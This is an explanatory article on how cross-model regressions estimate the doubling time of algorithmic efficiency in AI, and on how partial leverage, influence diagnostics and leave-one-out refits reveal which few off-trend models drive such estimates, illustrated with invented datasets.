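# How a few language models determine estimates of algorithmic progress: leverage and influence in fits on release date and compute

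## How a fit separates release date from compute

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as the company's GPT-3 from 2020, but it does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives this example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and adds that the term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, since much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

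All the estimates Ho collected for the rate of progress in pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) come from observing existing models, rather than from experiments that train old and new designs side by side. A researcher records the training computation, release date and performance of many models, then runs a regression that explains performance by computation and release date. Such a regression over separately built models is called a cross-model fit. Its main result is usually an efficiency doubling time, which is how long it takes for the computation needed for a given performance to halve.

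### What goes into the fit

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers often don't publish this figure, so researchers estimate it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) follows the usual rule of six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

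Performance is harder to measure, and two measures are common. One is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely ones. Lower is better, so a fit can use minus the logarithm of perplexity as its score. Perplexity is calculated from pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as the ability of a raw model to compress the information in text. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what the model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

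Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) cover that later stage, but each is useful only for a while, since early models all fail it and later ones all pass. A capability index avoids this problem by putting many benchmarks on one scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that the score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two, passing 50% where they are equal. They estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or compute. Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of the index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

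### From two coefficients to a doubling time

The simplest cross-model fit is a straight-line regression:

score = a + k · log10(compute) + b · year

The compute coefficient, k, is the gain in score from ten times as much training compute, among models with the same release date. The date coefficient, b, is the gain in score per year, among models with the same training compute. The constant a only sets the zero of the scale. The fit uses the logarithm of compute because performance tends to rise by roughly the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor.

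To get from there to efficiency, take two models with the same score, one of them released a year after the other. The later model gets b points from its date, so it needs b fewer points from compute. A factor of ten in compute is worth k points, which makes b points worth b/k factors of ten. Hence:

yearly efficiency gain = 10^(b/k)

Over T years the gain is 10^(bT/k). It reaches 2 when T = log10(2) · k/b, and in months that is:

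doubling time = 12 · log10(2) · k/b ≈ 3.61 · k/b

With k = 1 and b = 0.5, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 10^0.5, or 3.2, each year, and the doubling time is 7.2 months. (Some papers use natural logarithms. The yearly gain is then e^(b/k), and log10(2) in the doubling time becomes ln 2.)

Both results depend on k and b only through their ratio. The units of a capability index are arbitrary, but rescaling the index multiplies k and b by the same factor, so the doubling time doesn't change. Because only the ratio matters, an error in k matters as much as an error in b. If b stays at 0.5 and k falls from 1 to 0.5, the yearly gain rises from 3.2 times to 10 times, the same as if b had doubled. A fit can therefore have the right coefficient on time, b, and still be badly wrong about the speed of progress because it overestimates or underestimates the effect of compute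 on performance.

The ratio has a second reading. Taking k outside a bracket turns the regression into

score = a + k · [log10(compute) + (b/k) · year]

and the bracket is the logarithm of effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain accumulated so far. At 3.2 times a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one that took 10²⁵ FLOP with the methods of two years earlier.

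People outside statistics care about the doubling time mainly because of effective compute. Models of AI takeoff, which simulate how fast AI might improve once it does AI research itself, use the efficiency gain as a growth rate. In the Full Takeoff Model, which the researcher Tom Davidson built for the funder Open Philanthropy, the effective compute of the largest training run is software efficiency times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the newer AI Futures Model also sets its milestone for fully automated coding at a level of effective compute. In many models the rate also determines whether an intelligence explosion happens. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a parameter r, commonly estimated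 as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Software progress driven by AI accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The median r in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If everything else in that ratio stayed the same, a doubling time just over 20% longer would push r from 1.2 to below 1.

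The doubling time is uncertain by far more than 20%. Ho's 2026 survey found that published estimates of algorithmic progress, including their error bars, range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times, which means a doubling time between about 2 and 12 months.

### Why date and compute are hard to tell apart

Part of that spread arises because newer models are usually trained with more compute. The compute budgets of notable models have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a figure that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) takes from earlier work by Sevilla and Roldán. When a newer model scores higher, either the later release date or the extra compute could therefore be responsible. Statisticians call explanatory variables that move together in this way collinear.

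If every model lay exactly on a trend in which compute grows fourfold a year, or 0.6 factors of ten, the logarithm of compute would be a constant plus 0.6 · year. The yearly rise in score in the regression would then be 0.6k + b, and the data would determine only this sum. If scores rose by 1.1 points a year, for example, k = 1 and b = 0.5 would fit, but so would any other pair with 0.6k + b = 1.1, however many such models the data included.

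Three hypothetical models show what lets a fit separate the effect of release date from that of compute. Model A came out in 2022, used 10²³ FLOP and scores 10. Model B came out in 2024, used 16 times as much compute and scores 12.2. Both are on the trend. Model C also came out in 2024 but used 10²³ FLOP, the same as A.

| k | b | Predicted score of B | Predicted score of C | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
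|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 40× | 2.3 months |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 3.2× | 7.2 months |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 1.4× | 27 months |

Every row takes A's score as given and predicts B's exactly, although the rates of progress range from very fast to slow. Only C's score can be used to distinguish between the rows. C differs from A only in release date, so the gap between their scores equals two years of progress at rate b. Once b is known, k can be calculated from B's score.

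C is an off-trend model, meaning that its compute is far from what was usual at its release date. A large early model can also separate the effect of release date from that of compute. A model from 2022 with B's compute would differ from A only in compute, so comparing the two would give k, and b would follow from the known sum. The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 is a real example of comparing C with A. Ho combined it with the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, which serves as k, and estimated a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

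The table also shows how much one score can change the estimate. If C scores 11.6 instead of 11.0, the doubling time drops from 7.2 months to 2.3. Models on the trend gain about 0.6 points in six and a half months, and a developer might well gain that much by tuning C to the benchmarks. Because the sum stays fixed, a fit that puts k too high also puts b too low, and both errors lengthen the doubling time. Raising k from 1 to 1.5 would by itself lengthen it from 7.2 to 10.8 months, and the matching fall in b brings it to 27 months.

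Real models scatter around the trend, so a fit can always estimate b, with a precision that depends on how much they scatter. If r is the correlation between release date and the logarithm of compute, the standard error of b is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated and everything else were equal. That factor is 2.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. A large dataset can still hold little information about b, because adding a hundred models exactly on the trend would make the sum of the two effects more precise but do almost nothing to separate them.

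*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a more elaborate scaling law to the perplexities of 231 models and found a doubling time of 8 months. Epoch AI's summary of the paper lists the historical co-occurrence of compute scaling and better algorithms among its main limitations. Ho and colleagues gave the same warning when they ran the simple regression on their capability index as a side check, which estimated progress at about 20 times a year with a 95% interval of 7 to 40.

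Collinearity can also hide a mistake in the form of the regression. The formula assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute for small models as for large ones. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM grew from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the results are extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, two innovations account for 88% of the study's efficiency gains, measured in logarithms. If that is right, much of what looks like steady invention comes from a few old ideas that save proportionally more compute as scale grows. The two explanations look the same for models that follow the trend, because their compute rises with release date. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 88% figure depends on extrapolating across five orders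 of magnitude.

The formula also assumes that everyone who releases a model in the same year has equally good methods and data. Ho, who made this assumption in the 2024 study, now calls it clearly false. He reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that it could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives each developer its own term in the regression, and those terms account for 14% to 34% of the differences in performance. For a model on the trend, the developer's skill is mostly noise that averages out across the many models of similar date and size. Model C has no such neighbours, so if its developer was unusually good, the simple fit can account for that skill only by changing b.

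## Finding the models that carry the time trend

With three models, it is easy to see that C is the one that separates release date from compute. Real datasets hold a hundred or more models scattered around the trend, so a researcher needs to calculate each model's partial leverage. This is the model's share of the information that identifies one coefficient, here the date coefficient b. In a straight-line fit, partial leverage depends only on release dates and training compute, so a researcher can calculate it before looking at any scores.

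### A regression of date on compute

The calculation has three steps:

1. Regress release date on the logarithm of compute, with a constant.
2. Keep each model's residual, e. This is the number of years by which the model came out later than its compute would suggest. Small recent models have a large positive e and large early models a large negative one.
3. Square each residual and divide it by the sum of all the squares.

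partial leverage of model i = e_i² / Σe²

The shares add up to 100%, so with n models the average share is 1/n. In *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) trace the measure to Cook and Weisberg (1980) and advise researchers to calculate it for any coefficient they care about.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem explains why this works. In a least-squares regression, each coefficient depends only on the part of its variable that the other variables can't predict. To see this for b, multiply each model's regression equation by that model's e and add up the results. The residuals e sum to zero, so the constant a drops out. They are uncorrelated with log-compute, so the term in k drops out, and for a similar reason the errors of the fit do too. That leaves Σ(e · score) = b · Σ(e · year). Since Σ(e · year) equals Σe², it follows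 that:

b = Σ(e · score) / Σe²

The estimate of b is therefore a weighted sum of scores, and each model's weight is its e divided by Σe². If every score contains an independent error of the same typical size, each model adds to the variance of b in proportion to its squared weight. Its share of that variance equals its partial leverage, and this share is what "information" means here. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, had already derived the same ratio from the variance of a coefficient.

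### Eight models, worked in full

In an invented dataset, six models follow a trend on which log-compute rises by one unit (a factor of ten) each year. Two more are off the trend. Model A is early and large, and Model B is late and small. (These letters have nothing to do with the three models of the earlier example.)

| Model | Year | Log-compute | Date residual e | Partial leverage for b | Partial leverage for k | Ordinary leverage |
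|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 0 | 0 | −0.42 | 1.0% | 14.9% | 0.48 |
| On trend | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 0.25 |
| On trend | 2 | 2 | −0.08 | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.14 |
| On trend | 3 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.14 |
| On trend | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 0.25 |
| On trend | 5 | 5 | 0.42 | 1.0% | 14.9% | 0.48 |
| A | 0 | 3 | −2.92 | 48.6% | 29.2% | 0.625 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2.92 | 48.6% | 29.2% | 0.625 |

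The regression of date on log-compute has a slope of 15/18, or 0.83, and passes through the point where both equal 2.5. It predicts a release date of year 2.92 for a model with A's compute, but A came out in year 0, so its residual is −2.92. B's residual is the same size with the opposite sign. The squared residuals sum to 17.5, of which A and B contribute 8.51 each, or 48.6%. Two of the eight models therefore account for 97% of the information on b. The same calculation for the compute coefficient k uses a regression of log-compute on date, and A and B together account for 58% of the information on k.

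The other six models still matter for the estimate of b. Their scores rise by k + b a year, and they give a precise estimate of that sum. The gap between B's score and A's is five years of progress minus one unit of compute, or 5b − k. Adding the two quantities gives 6b. Nearly all the uncertainty in b comes from the gap, because it depends on only two scores.

Extra models on the trend add little information about b. Replacing each of the six with ten identical copies increases the dataset from 8 models to 62, but raises the sum of squared date residuals only from 17.5 to 17.9. The information on b therefore grows by under 3%, and A and B account for 99.7% of the new total.

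A researcher can check all this by eye on an added-variable plot. The horizontal axis shows each model's date residual, e. The vertical axis shows the residual from a regression of score on log-compute, which is the model's score minus the score predicted from its compute. A straight line fitted to these points has slope b, the date coefficient from the full regression. JMP's *Statistical Details for Leverage Plots* (2023) traces the name "added-variable plot" to Cook and Weisberg (1982) and the alternative "partial-regression leverage plot" to Belsley, Kuh and Welsch (1980).

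Points farther from zero horizontally on the plot have more leverage. In the example, six points lie within half a year of zero, while A is almost three years to the left and B almost three years to the right. According to *Effect leverage plot*, a page from Analyse-it's software manual, points that collapse towards a vertical line, as the six on-trend models do here, are a sign of collinearity. Welsch and Kuh describe a similar picture for a simple regression, with a tight cluster and one remote point, and remark that there might effectively be only two data points. They add that the remote point may still be valuable evidence. A model with high leverage deserves checking, but its score may be correct.

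It does affect what b describes, though. Aronow and Samii (2016), in *Does Regression Produce Representative Estimates of Causal Effects?*, point out that multiple regression weights some cases far more than others, so the "effective sample" behind an estimate may be quite unlike the full sample. If small models have improved faster than large ones, for instance, no single b applies to all models. The fit then returns an average in which off-trend models have most of the weight, even if the dataset includes every notable model ever released.

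### What the standard diagnostics miss

Most statistical software reports ordinary leverage, also called the hat value and written h. It measures how much a model's fitted score changes when its actual score changes by one point. For example, if A's score rose by one point, its fitted score would rise by 0.625. Hat values lie between 0 and 1 and sum to p, the number of coefficients, which is 3 here, including the constant.

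Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, suggested examining any point with h above 2p/n, twice the average h. The rule is also often credited to Belsley, Kuh and Welsch's book. With eight models the cutoff is 6/8 = 0.75, so it doesn't flag A or B, which both have h = 0.625. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for diagnostic measures in Fit Regression Model* uses the smaller of 3p/n and 0.99. That is 0.99 here, so it doesn't flag them either.

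The cutoff fails partly because the dataset is small. Welsch and Kuh justified 2p/n by assuming normally distributed explanatory variables and taking 2 as the 95% point of an F distribution, which is about right for moderately large samples. With three coefficients and eight models, the true 95% point is 5.8. Hoaglin and Welsch also offer an exact version of the test and recommend tagging points that are significant at the 10% level. A's test statistic is 3.3, below the threshold of 3.8, so this test doesn't tag A either. In the dataset of 62 models, the 2p/n rule tags both A and B, which have hat values of 0.52 against a cutoff of 0.10.

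A second problem remains in datasets of any size, because ordinary leverage mixes up information about different coefficients. In a regression on date and log-compute, it splits into three parts:

h = 1/n + (squared distance from mean log-compute, as a share of the total) + (partial leverage for date)

The hat value is 0.125 + 0.014 + 0.486 = 0.625 for A and 0.125 + 0.347 + 0.010, or about 0.48, for the last model on the trend. These totals are fairly similar, but A provides 49 times as much of the information on b, which is the third term. A record-breaking training run can have a high hat value simply because it is so large, yet add almost nothing to the estimate of progress over time.

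Hoaglin and Welsch's own example has the same structure with real data. They explain the strength of ten wooden beams by specific gravity and moisture content, which tend to move in opposite directions. Beam 4 is unusually dry for its density, though it is not extreme in either property, and they note that the two effects would be much harder to separate without it. Its hat value of 0.604 barely exceeds the usual cutoff of 0.6. Beam 1, on the other side of the band formed by the rest, is well below the cutoff at 0.418. Yet partial leverages calculated from their data show that these two beams provide the largest shares of the information on the moisture coefficient, about 43% from beam 4 and 32% from beam 1.

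The standard check for collinearity, the variance inflation factor, also fails to reveal the problem. It equals 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between date and log-compute, and is the square of the earlier multiplier for the standard error of b. In the example r is 0.65 and the factor is 1.7, well below the usual textbook thresholds of 5 or 10. It is low only because of A and B. Without them the correlation would be exactly 1 and the factor infinite. Statisticians call such points collinearity-reducing. They matter because date and log-compute are collinear in the rest of the data, but including them hides that collinearity from the check.

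In the dataset with 62 models, the factor rises to 10.4 even though b is slightly more precise than before. The extra models raise the correlation, but they also increase the total spread of dates, and the two changes almost cancel. Σe² and the number of models it comes from are a better guide to how well the data determine b.

MacKinnon and colleagues summarize that second quantity with an "effective number" of groups, a measure proposed by other econometricians. When every observation is its own group, it equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared partial leverages. It would be 8 if all eight models had equal shares, but it is 2.1 here and 2.0 in the dataset of 62. Such low values also cast doubt on the confidence interval. MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations by Young (2022), based on 1,309 regressions from 30 published papers, in which inference was much less reliable when one or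 two groups had high leverage. Those were instrumental-variable regressions in economics, so the size of the effect may differ for AI models, but the mechanism is the same.

### Doubling times and model families

The efficiency doubling time depends on b/k, so a model can also affect it through k. Repeating the three steps with fitted effective compute, log-compute + (b/k) · year, in place of log-compute gives each model's share of the information on the ratio. The b/k in this formula is the estimated value. This works because a small change in b/k is proportional to Δb − (b/k)Δk, which is the coefficient date would have in a regression on date and effective compute.

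In the example, if b is half of k, A and B each account for 48.6% of the information on the ratio, which coincidentally equals their share for b alone. If b equals k, they each account for 44.9%. The on-trend models' share is then slightly larger, but the conclusion hardly changes.

Developers often release a family of models, in several sizes but with the same recipe, and these models don't provide independent evidence. MacKinnon and colleagues extend partial leverage to groups by adding up the members' shares, which is correct if the members' errors are independent. If a developer's skill raises every score in the family by the same amount, we have to add the residuals before squaring. Two small recent models with residuals of 2 years each would count as 4 + 4 = 8 with independent errors, but as (2 + 2)² = 16 with a shared error.

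Shared errors can also cancel. If one developer had made both A and B, and its skill added the same amount to both scores, b wouldn't change, because the two weights are −1/6 and +1/6. Shared errors don't cancel this way in a family with only small recent models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, limited the problem by using at most three models from any paper, which removed about 50 models. This keeps a long list of near-identical models from dominating the fit, but three small recent models from one paper can still hold a large share of the weight.

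### When the fitted curve isn't a straight line

The study by Ho and colleagues doesn't use the simple regression. Their preferred curve predicts loss (the logarithm of perplexity) as the sum of a part due to limited model size and a part due to limited training data. In slightly simplified notation:

loss = P + Q

P = p · N^(−α) · e^(−μt)

Q = q · D^(−β) · e^(−νt)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the release date in years. The letter e now stands for the base of natural logarithms. The exponents α and β describe the gains from scale, while μ and ν describe the yearly gains at fixed scale. The constants p and q differ between benchmarks.

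There is no single column of dates to regress on anything here. Statisticians get around this by replacing the curve with the flat surface that touches it at the estimated coefficients, called the tangent plane. In practice, the researcher replaces each explanatory variable by the derivative of predicted loss with respect to its coefficient:

| Coefficient | Value that replaces the variable |
|---|---|
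| μ | −t · P |
| ν | −t · Q |
| α | −ln(N) · P |
| β | −ln(D) · Q |
| ln p, for the model's own benchmark | P |
| ln q, for the model's own benchmark | Q |

The last two are zero for every other benchmark. To get partial leverage for μ, regress its column on all the other columns, without a constant, and then square the residuals and divide by their sum as before. (If the fit minimises errors in the logarithm of loss, divide every derivative by predicted loss first.)

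Date is now multiplied by P or Q. If two models have the same date but P is half as large for one of them, its entry in the column for μ is also half as large. Before adjusting for the other columns, leverage is proportional to the square of that entry, so this model has a quarter of the other's leverage. Models with high remaining loss therefore have more leverage. Unlike in a straight-line fit, a model's leverage also depends on the estimated coefficients, and so indirectly on all the scores.

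Efficiency has two sources in this curve, so its growth rate is μ/α + ν/β a year, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by that. To find each model's share for the growth rate as a whole, let V be the table of derivatives with one row per model, and let c hold the derivatives of the growth rate: 1/α for μ, −μ/α² for α, 1/β for ν, −ν/β² for β, and zero for the constants. The models' weights are then

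w = V(VᵀV)⁻¹c

and each model's share is its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In a straight-line fit, the same formula gives the partial leverages above. It is better to use the growth rate than the doubling time, because a growth rate can pass smoothly through zero, while the doubling time shoots off to infinity and comes back negative.

Some researchers stabilise such fits by adding a penalty on the coefficients, which also supplies information. Welsch and Kuh show that one can treat the common quadratic penalty used in ridge regression as extra rows of data, which have their own leverage. If those rows hold a large share of the leverage for μ, the estimate of progress depends heavily on the penalty and correspondingly less on any language model.

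The tangent plane is only an approximation, and SAS's *Measures of Nonlinearity and Diagnostics* contrasts it with Jacobian leverage, the actual rate at which a fitted value changes with the observed one. The two are identical only if the curve fits every point exactly or is really a straight-line model in disguise. In matrix form:

tangent-plane leverage = diagonal of V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Jacobian leverage = diagonal of V(VᵀV − R)⁻¹Vᵀ

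R adds up each model's residual times the second derivatives of the curve at that model. The tangent-plane approximation therefore breaks down when the curve bends sharply and the residuals are large, as they may be for an off-trend model that fits badly. With a single coefficient, if VᵀV were 10 and R were 4, every leverage would be 10/6 times its tangent-plane value, so a model with a tangent-plane leverage of 0.7 would have an actual leverage of 1.17. A leverage above 1 is impossible in linear regression, but St. Laurent and Cook (1992), in *Leverage and superleverage in nonlinear regression*, showed that it can happen in nonlinear regression and named it superleverage. A researcher can calculate both versions and rely on the tangent-plane one only where they agree. Both versions describe the effect of small changes in scores. Removing a model is a large change, so measuring its effect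 requires a new fit.

### Choices that change the answer

Partial leverage describes one particular regression, and a different specification of the same data can put different models at the top of the list.

The first choice is between log and raw compute. If the eight-model regression uses raw compute, A's share for b falls from 48.6% to 20% and B's from 48.6% to 39%, while the share of the smallest model on the trend rises from 1% to 20%. The effective number of models rises from 2.1 to 4.0 because the regression fails to control for compute. On a raw scale, models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute are practically identical next to one with 100,000, so the regression attributes much of what they gained from scale to their release dates. The largest model has a hat value of 0.99 and determines k almost alone. Evenly spread leverage therefore doesn't make the estimate of b reliable if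 the regression has the wrong form.

Researchers must also decide whether to combine parameters and data into compute or enter them separately. A small model trained on far more text than usual may have ordinary compute for its date, which puts it on the trend in a regression on compute alone, but it can be well off the trend when parameters and data are entered separately. Separate terms can increase an individual model's share of Σe² for date. They cannot increase Σe² itself, because two variables predict release dates at least as well as their combination does. Ho and colleagues' curve has separate terms and two yearly rates, so it needs two lists of partial leverages, plus the combined one for the growth rate.

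Benchmark constants can matter more than either. A separate constant for each benchmark stops an easy test from looking like progress, but it also means that only comparisons within a benchmark can identify b. Suppose that researchers tested A and the first three on-trend models on one benchmark, and B and the last three on another. With a constant for each benchmark, Σe² falls from 17.5 to 5.4, which makes the standard error of b 1.8 times as large if the scores are equally noisy. The shares change even more:

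| Model | Share for b, one constant | Share for b, a constant per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 48.6% | 15.0% |
| B | 48.6% | 15.0% |
| On trend, year 2 | 0.04% | 26.7% |
| On trend, year 3 | 0.04% | 26.7% |

The model from year 2 hardly mattered before, but it matters now because it is the latest model on its benchmark and has less compute than A, which came out two years earlier. Constants for each developer have a similar effect, since they restrict the comparison to models from the same developer. Researchers should therefore calculate partial leverage with exactly the terms in the final fit, and recalculate it whenever those terms change.

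## Removing models and refitting

Partial leverage shows how far a model could move the date coefficient, whatever its score. Influence is how far the model actually moves the estimate, and the most direct way to measure it is a leave-one-out refit. The researcher removes one model, repeats the whole fit, records the new doubling time, and puts the model back before removing the next. A hundred models require a hundred extra fits, which a computer finishes almost at once if the fit is a linear regression.

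The eight invented models from the previous section illustrate what these refits can reveal and what they miss. Suppose the true coefficients are k = 1 and b = 0.5, giving a doubling time of 7.2 months, and the scores have no random noise. Model A is still the early, large model, Model B is the late, small one, and the other six follow the trend.

### One wrong score

In Case 1, B scores 0.5 points too high, perhaps because its developer tuned it to the benchmark. Every other score is correct.

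| Model removed | b | k | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.583 | 0.917 | 5.7 months |
| B | 0.500 | 1.000 | 7.2 months |
| A | 0.667 | 0.833 | 4.5 months |
| Any one on-trend model | 0.580 to 0.586 | 0.902 to 0.931 | 5.6 to 5.7 months |

One wrong score out of eight shortens the estimated doubling time by a fifth, yet B's residual (its recorded score minus its fitted score) is only 0.19. B has a hat value of 0.625, so the fit moves five-eighths of the way towards the wrong score and leaves only three-eighths of the error in the residual. *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes, gives the general rule that the variance of a point's residual is 1 − h times the variance of the noise, where h is the point's hat value. A researcher who looks only for large residuals will therefore tend to overlook errors in the models that most affect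 the fit.

Straight-line regressions don't even need the extra fits. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, restate the standard formula for removing one observation. For the date coefficient it becomes

b without model i = b − (e_i / Σe²) · u_i / (1 − h_i)

where e_i is the model's date residual from the previous section and u_i is the residual of its score. For B the correction is (1/6) · 0.1875/0.375 = 0.083, which takes b from 0.583 back to 0.5.

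We can't tell from the table which score is wrong. A's residual is also 0.19, with the same sign as B's, and removing A shifts b as much as removing B does, but in the other direction. The seven remaining models fit perfectly whichever of the two is removed. We would need outside knowledge about A or B, or more off-trend models, to determine whether progress doubles efficiency every 7.2 months or every 4.5.

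*Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) describes two well-known weaknesses of single deletions. One is swamping, in which outliers make a nearby normal point look influential. Case 1 is similar, since A's score is correct but the refits make A look as suspicious as B. The other is masking, in which an influential point goes undetected.

### From the coefficients to the doubling time

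Removing B changes k as well as b, and the doubling time depends on both. For small changes,

change in b/k ≈ (change in b − (b/k) · change in k) / k

Removing B lowers b by 0.083 and raises k by 0.083. With b/k at 0.636, the formula gives a change in b/k of −0.149. The true change is −0.136, which the formula gives exactly if we divide by the new k instead of the old one. Nearly 40% of the change comes from k, so a researcher who follows only the date coefficient would miss that part of B's influence.

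Statistical software usually reports influence in standardised form. DFBETAS is the change in one coefficient divided by its standard error, and University of Virginia Library's *Detecting Influential Points in Regression with DFBETA(S)* gives it as

DFBETAS = (b − b without model i) / (s · √C)

Here s is the typical size of the residuals in the fit without model i, and C is a diagonal entry of the matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹, which equals 1/Σe² for the date coefficient. In Case 1 the DFBETAS of A and B are infinite, because the remaining scores fit perfectly when either model is removed, so s is zero. With ordinary scatter of 0.3 points, a shift of 0.083 in b would be about 1.2 standard errors. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch suggested a general cutoff of 2 and a size-adjusted cutoff of 2/√n, which is 0.71 for eight models. The shift would exceed the size-adjusted cutoff but not the general one.

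Cook's distance combines the changes in all the coefficients into one number. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, based it on the confidence ellipsoid, the region of coefficient values that are compatible with the data. With p coefficients, and s now taken from the full fit, it is

D = u² · h / (p · s² · (1 − h)²)

In Case 1 it is 2.8 for both A and B and at most 0.12 for the others. A common rule of thumb is to examine any point above 1.

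Cook's distance covers every coefficient, so it can also flag models that hardly affect the doubling time. Suppose B's score is correct and the largest on-trend model's score is 0.5 too high instead. That model's Cook's distance is 1.6, but the estimated doubling time is 7.5 months, only slightly above the true 7.2. The error mainly changes the sum k + b and has little effect on b/k.

Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, complained of a "bewilderingly large number" of influence measures and concluded that three of them, with some graphs, are enough. For a doubling time, the most useful graph is a simpler one that shows b/k after removing each model in turn, sorted from the smallest value to the largest, with the models at both ends labelled by name.

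Removing a model should mean removing everything that depends on it, including its scores on every benchmark. If the fit uses a capability index, the model's scores also helped set the difficulty of each benchmark, so a full refit recalculates the index too. When the fit uses a curve rather than a straight line, it is worth starting each refit from several initial values, because otherwise a sudden jump in the estimate may come from the optimiser settling on a different solution.

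### Two wrong scores that agree

In Case 2, B still scores 0.5 too high, and A now scores 0.5 too low. The fit gives b = 0.667, k = 0.833 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is much too short, yet all eight residuals are zero. Removing either A or B doesn't change the fit, because the other one and the on-trend models give the same answer. The estimate stays the same in every leave-one-out refit.

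Removing both A and B leaves b unidentified. The six on-trend models determine only that k + b = 1.5, so any doubling time is possible. Some software reports a missing value, but a routine that picks the smallest coefficients that fit will return k = b = 0.75 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. That doubling time comes from the routine's tie-breaking rule, and it would change if dates were in months instead of years.

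Case 2 is an extreme form of masking. These eight scores are exactly what we would see if the true doubling time were 4.5 months, so no statistical test on them can reveal the errors. Removing A and B only shows that no other models support the estimate. Partial leverage had already shown this, since the two models provide 97% of the information about b.

Masking is easier to detect when other off-trend models remain. If B's developer had released a second model with the same date, compute and error as B in Case 1, where A is correct, the estimate would be 5.4 months. Removing either B or the second model would raise it only to 5.7 months, but removing both would raise it to 7.2. The joint removal changes the estimate by 1.8 months, compared with a total of 0.6 for the two single removals. Model families are likely to produce this pattern because their members have similar release dates and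 compute and may share errors.

### Why cross-validation doesn't replace these refits

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses the same refits to measure how well the regression predicts new models. After removing each model, the researcher predicts its score from the fit to the others, then averages the prediction errors. This calculation doesn't use the doubling time from each refit.

In Case 2, every refit predicts the omitted score perfectly, so the cross-validation error is zero even though the doubling time is wrong and the date coefficient depends on two models. In Case 1, the prediction errors are 0.5 for both A and B and at most 0.12 for the others. A regression without a date term would miss A by 1.8 points and B by 2.2. The cross-validation results therefore strongly support including the date, but almost all of that support comes from A and B.

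Predicting an on-trend model's score requires only a good estimate of k + b, so adding more on-trend models would make the average error even less informative about b. Cross-validation is a reasonable way to choose between formulas for predicting scores, but it can't show that the chosen formula reliably separates the effect of time from that of compute.

### Searching for influential sets

Finding masked models requires removing several at once. If the sets removed are small, a researcher can try every combination. A dataset of 231 models, the size of the one in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, contains 26,565 pairs and about 2 million triples. At one second per refit, the pairs would take just over seven hours and the triples more than three weeks. Straight-line regressions run much faster, so even the triples are easy to test.

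The number of sets soon becomes too large to test them all, though. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that 400 observations contain over a billion sets of four, and that refitting without each one would take more than 33 years at one second per fit. They define the most influential set as the one whose removal changes the result most, among all sets up to a chosen size, and offer a fast approximation.

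One method for choosing which models to remove gives each model a weight of 1 and calculates how quickly the result changes as that weight falls slightly. In a straight-line regression, this rate is the model's residual times the number that multiplies its outcome in the estimate. The method removes the models with the largest rates in the chosen direction. Refitting once without them gives the exact change for that set, and the largest change in that direction from removing any set of the same size must be at least as big. The method works for any smooth function of the coefficients, including b/k, and for curves fitted by minimising a smooth loss.

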